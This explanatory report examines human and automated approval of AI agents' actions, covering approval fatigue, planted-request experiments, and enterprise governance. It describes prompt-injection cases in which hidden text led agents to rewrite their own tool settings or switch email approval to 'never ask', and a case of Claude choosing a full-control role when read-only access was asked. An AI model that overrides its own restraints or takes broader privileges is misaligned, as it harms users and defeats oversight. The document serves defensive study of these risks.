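In the same survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that close checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Usage data suggest even less scrutiny. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval.

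A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, d the share of bad requests that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of good requests that the reviewer rejects. Then

approval rate = 1 − [b·d + (1 − b)·f].

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer catches bad requests. If 1% of requests are bad, a reviewer who rejects all of them and 2% of the good ones approves about 97% of requests, and so does a reviewer who misses every bad request and rejects 3% of the good ones. To tell the two apart, researchers have to plant bad requests and check whether each reviewer rejects them.

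### Tests with planted requests and errors

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software showed a permission prompt for one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which blocks tool calls that look dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

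The testers were not protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live account. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous. A request to delete a plausible but wrong bucket would be harder to catch. Anthropic published the results to justify making its automated reviewer the default, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in this test. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is still far too large to be chance.

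In a second experiment, people who had fewer requests to judge did not judge them more strictly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading private messages. One group judged every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

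| Result | Asked every time | Model reviews first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so few decisions were made in advance. Those who chose "never" didn't see the corresponding prompts, which may partly explain the high approval rate among those who did.

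The model in the second group referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. Better detection would not have prevented these approvals. Some may have been sensible, because Yan counted an action as excessive if nobody had assigned it. Most participants, for example, were happy for the assistant to phone the airport about their flight.

People also miss errors when they review finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 participants six short Python tasks and a coding agent that sometimes introduced a mistake the visible checks didn't catch. Participants found and corrected 28 of 71 such mistakes (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

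In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but they often repeated a supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds, so only a test with a refund or a close reading of the code would reveal the error. Similarly, an engineer who scans a list of six buckets for anything odd could miss the one holding tax records because its name looks ordinary.

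A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the test needs repeating.

### Amazon's argument against routine approval

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued that having a person approve an agent's actions "isn't necessarily the gold standard". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compared reviewers to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less careful after weeks of false alarms, until someone misses a real emergency. He expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to start well but "pretty quickly" do a poor job. The drop from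 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test, published two months later, fits his prediction.

Brandwine prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, the logs record whom it worked for, and that person remains responsible for what it does. To limit what can go wrong, Amazon sets fixed prohibitions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent and narrower policies for each task. The company keeps an accountable owner without requiring that person to approve every step, but it loses the other benefit of approval, which is the chance that the owner would notice a mistake in time.

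Other companies have taken similar positions. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, described a move towards AI-led cyberdefence that people oversee. IBM warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". This applies to a reviewer who faces hundreds of prompts a day and is blamed for a deletion that nobody could have checked properly.

Hembree (2026) replies in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon has a commercial interest in removing human checkpoints because they slow down the agents it sells. He accepts that the loss of attention is real.

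Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after outages earlier in the year. But having a person between the agent and the live system did not prevent one incident, which Amazon traced to an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

The two positions are compatible because a senior engineer who reviews a few important changes has a very different job from a developer who answers a prompt every few seconds. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people engage more with a whole plan, although they may reject plans for reasons other than safety, such as disliking the design.

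### Approval that an attacker could get around

An attentive reviewer can't stop an action that never produces a prompt. Researchers published two such cases in July 2026.

*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) reports research on Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, carried out with Eran Segal of Kodem Security. Kiro asked for approval before risky operations, but it could edit, without asking, the settings file that lists its connected tools and the commands that start them. It then ran the commands in that file. Hidden text on a web page could therefore make Kiro run an attacker's program on the developer's computer, even though the developer had approved only reading the page. Kiro sometimes warned about the changed settings, but it loaded them whatever the developer answered.

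The researchers reported the flaw on 11 February, and AWS told them on 3 April that it had deployed a fix. They confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130. AWS did not assign this flaw a CVE number, though it assigned one to a closely related flaw that it credits to the security company Cymulate. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes that related flaw as insufficient restrictions on writing to files that can trigger commands, and lists it as fixed in version 0.11.

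The second case concerned ChatGPT's tool for building workplace agents. Zenity Labs found that a link could contain instructions that the tool followed as soon as a signed-in user clicked it. They could change the new agent's approval setting for sending email from "always ask" to "never ask". The agent could then use accounts the victim had already connected, without showing a prompt. Zenity reported the problem on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it within four days. OpenAI removed the part of the link that contained the instructions and detected no abuse, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*.

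In both products, the agent could change the settings meant to restrain it. Removing the link feature blocked one route for hostile text, but any other route would pose the same danger if the text could still instruct the agent to turn approvals off. The invented company should therefore keep its approval rules where the assistant has no permission to write, and the deletion tool itself should refuse to run without a valid approval.

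### Asking less often and showing more

A company can reduce approval prompts by asking only about irreversible actions. For the engineer's request, the assistant might make 100 calls to read labels, logs and tickets before it deletes anything, and one prompt naming the six buckets could replace a separate prompt for each call. Practitioners report a similar approach, and 76.6% of those in Salerno's survey say they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully.

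Software then has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools by their consequences, using their names and descriptions. When a simulated user banned one kind of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that performed it. Reading a file can also do irreversible harm if a copy reaches a stranger, so the list of irreversible actions must include sending data out.

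A better approval prompt would show the exact change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, an automatic approval had allowed the action. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short command that runs a script looks routine whatever the script contains.

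*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers on pairs of tasks in which the agent proposed the same command, which was destructive in one workspace and harmless in the other. Approvers that used only the text blocked destructive and harmless cases alike. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms. Caper, a system that observed the actual effects, reduced both and wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless cases.

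People might benefit from the same information, but they don't always understand the evidence they see. In five of the 35 tasks where Dissanayake's participants produced a result that exposed the hidden mistake, they didn't realise what it meant. For the engineer, a useful preview would show each bucket's name, owner, number of files and date of last use, and flag any buckets the company has marked as records.

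### Undo and automated review

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake after the deletion is ordered. Railway introduced a 48-hour delay after the PocketOS accident. That is long enough for a production database, because customers complain within minutes, but too short for the tax records, which nobody opens for eleven months of the year. The company could set a longer delay for rarely used storage, but it would have to pay for that storage until the delay ended. The assistant's role must also lack permission to shorten the delay.

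Automated reviewers don't get tired, and in Anthropic's test, one blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed. Adding a person as inattentive as the testers behind the reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also describes an internal case similar to cloud administration where Claude was asked for read-only access to billing and chose a role with full control of the account, but the reviewer stopped it.

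Other evidence for automated review is weaker. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models running with the automated reviewer, and none succeeded. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off, so the test could reveal little about what the reviewer added. Apollo Research separately attacked the reviewer itself, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include deleting a company's storage.

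A reviewer could also learn from the user's earlier choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people decide which data an agent may use, as a basis for automating those decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system trained on a tired engineer's clicks might learn to approve everything.

### Approval by voice

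None of these user studies tested spoken approval, and speech makes two of the problems worse. The first is length. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, an assistant that uses 12 words for each bucket needs about half a minute to describe six and more than three minutes to describe 40. Unlike a reader, a listener can't look back at a suspicious entry and has to compare names from memory. Summarising the change as "six unused buckets" would leave out the names, which the engineer needs to check.

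The second problem is that anyone in the room can say "yes". Speaker verification is too unreliable to authorise a deletion by itself, and a one-word answer contains very little speech to verify. The assistant can use Sesame's remedy, taking the request by voice and sending the exact list to the engineer's phone, where the engineer can read it and confirm after unlocking the device. This is less convenient, but only for the few actions that need approval.

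### What organisations report

Companies' accounts of how they control agents are harder to assess than these experiments. AWS's *Reimagine 2026*, as described in Markovic's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026), draws on confidential 45-to-60-minute interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries. It recommends starting an agent under human approval and giving it more autonomy once it has proved reliable: "Treat it like probation for a new hire". It also advises companies to set security limits outside the agent.

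The interviews show which problems executives recognise. Some said that teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval. Staff at the Brazilian bank Bradesco classify each AI project by whether it involves personal data, runs live and must keep a person in the loop, and the answers determine the controls. But people in open interviews don't all answer the same fixed question, so the interviews can't show what share of companies work this way. AWS also sells the kind of controls the report recommends.

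*Reimagine 2026* also cites a survey of European businesses that AWS commissioned from Strand Partners. Of the businesses surveyed, 24% had a documented approach to responsible AI use and 10% had a data governance strategy. Neither figure measures agents' permissions, and a company with a written policy may still run every agent under one broad role.

The interviews contain estimates of AI use instead of counts from inventories. The chief information officer of Boston University thinks that 40 to 50 percent of people there use AI at least weekly, some "going rogue" outside the systems the university provides. Another executive estimated that unapproved AI is ten times as big a problem as earlier unapproved software. Neither can list tools that nobody has told them about, and a survey that asked for the number of agents would also miss unreported ones.

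Survey respondents can answer honestly and still be wrong about what their credentials allow. Before the deletion, the founder of PocketOS would probably have told a surveyor that his company's Railway token could only manage domain names. Answers about incidents can also be incomplete, because a company can report only the thefts its logs let it detect. A survey could reduce these errors by asking respondents to export the permissions of each agent's role and the date the role was last used, which AWS and other providers can supply.
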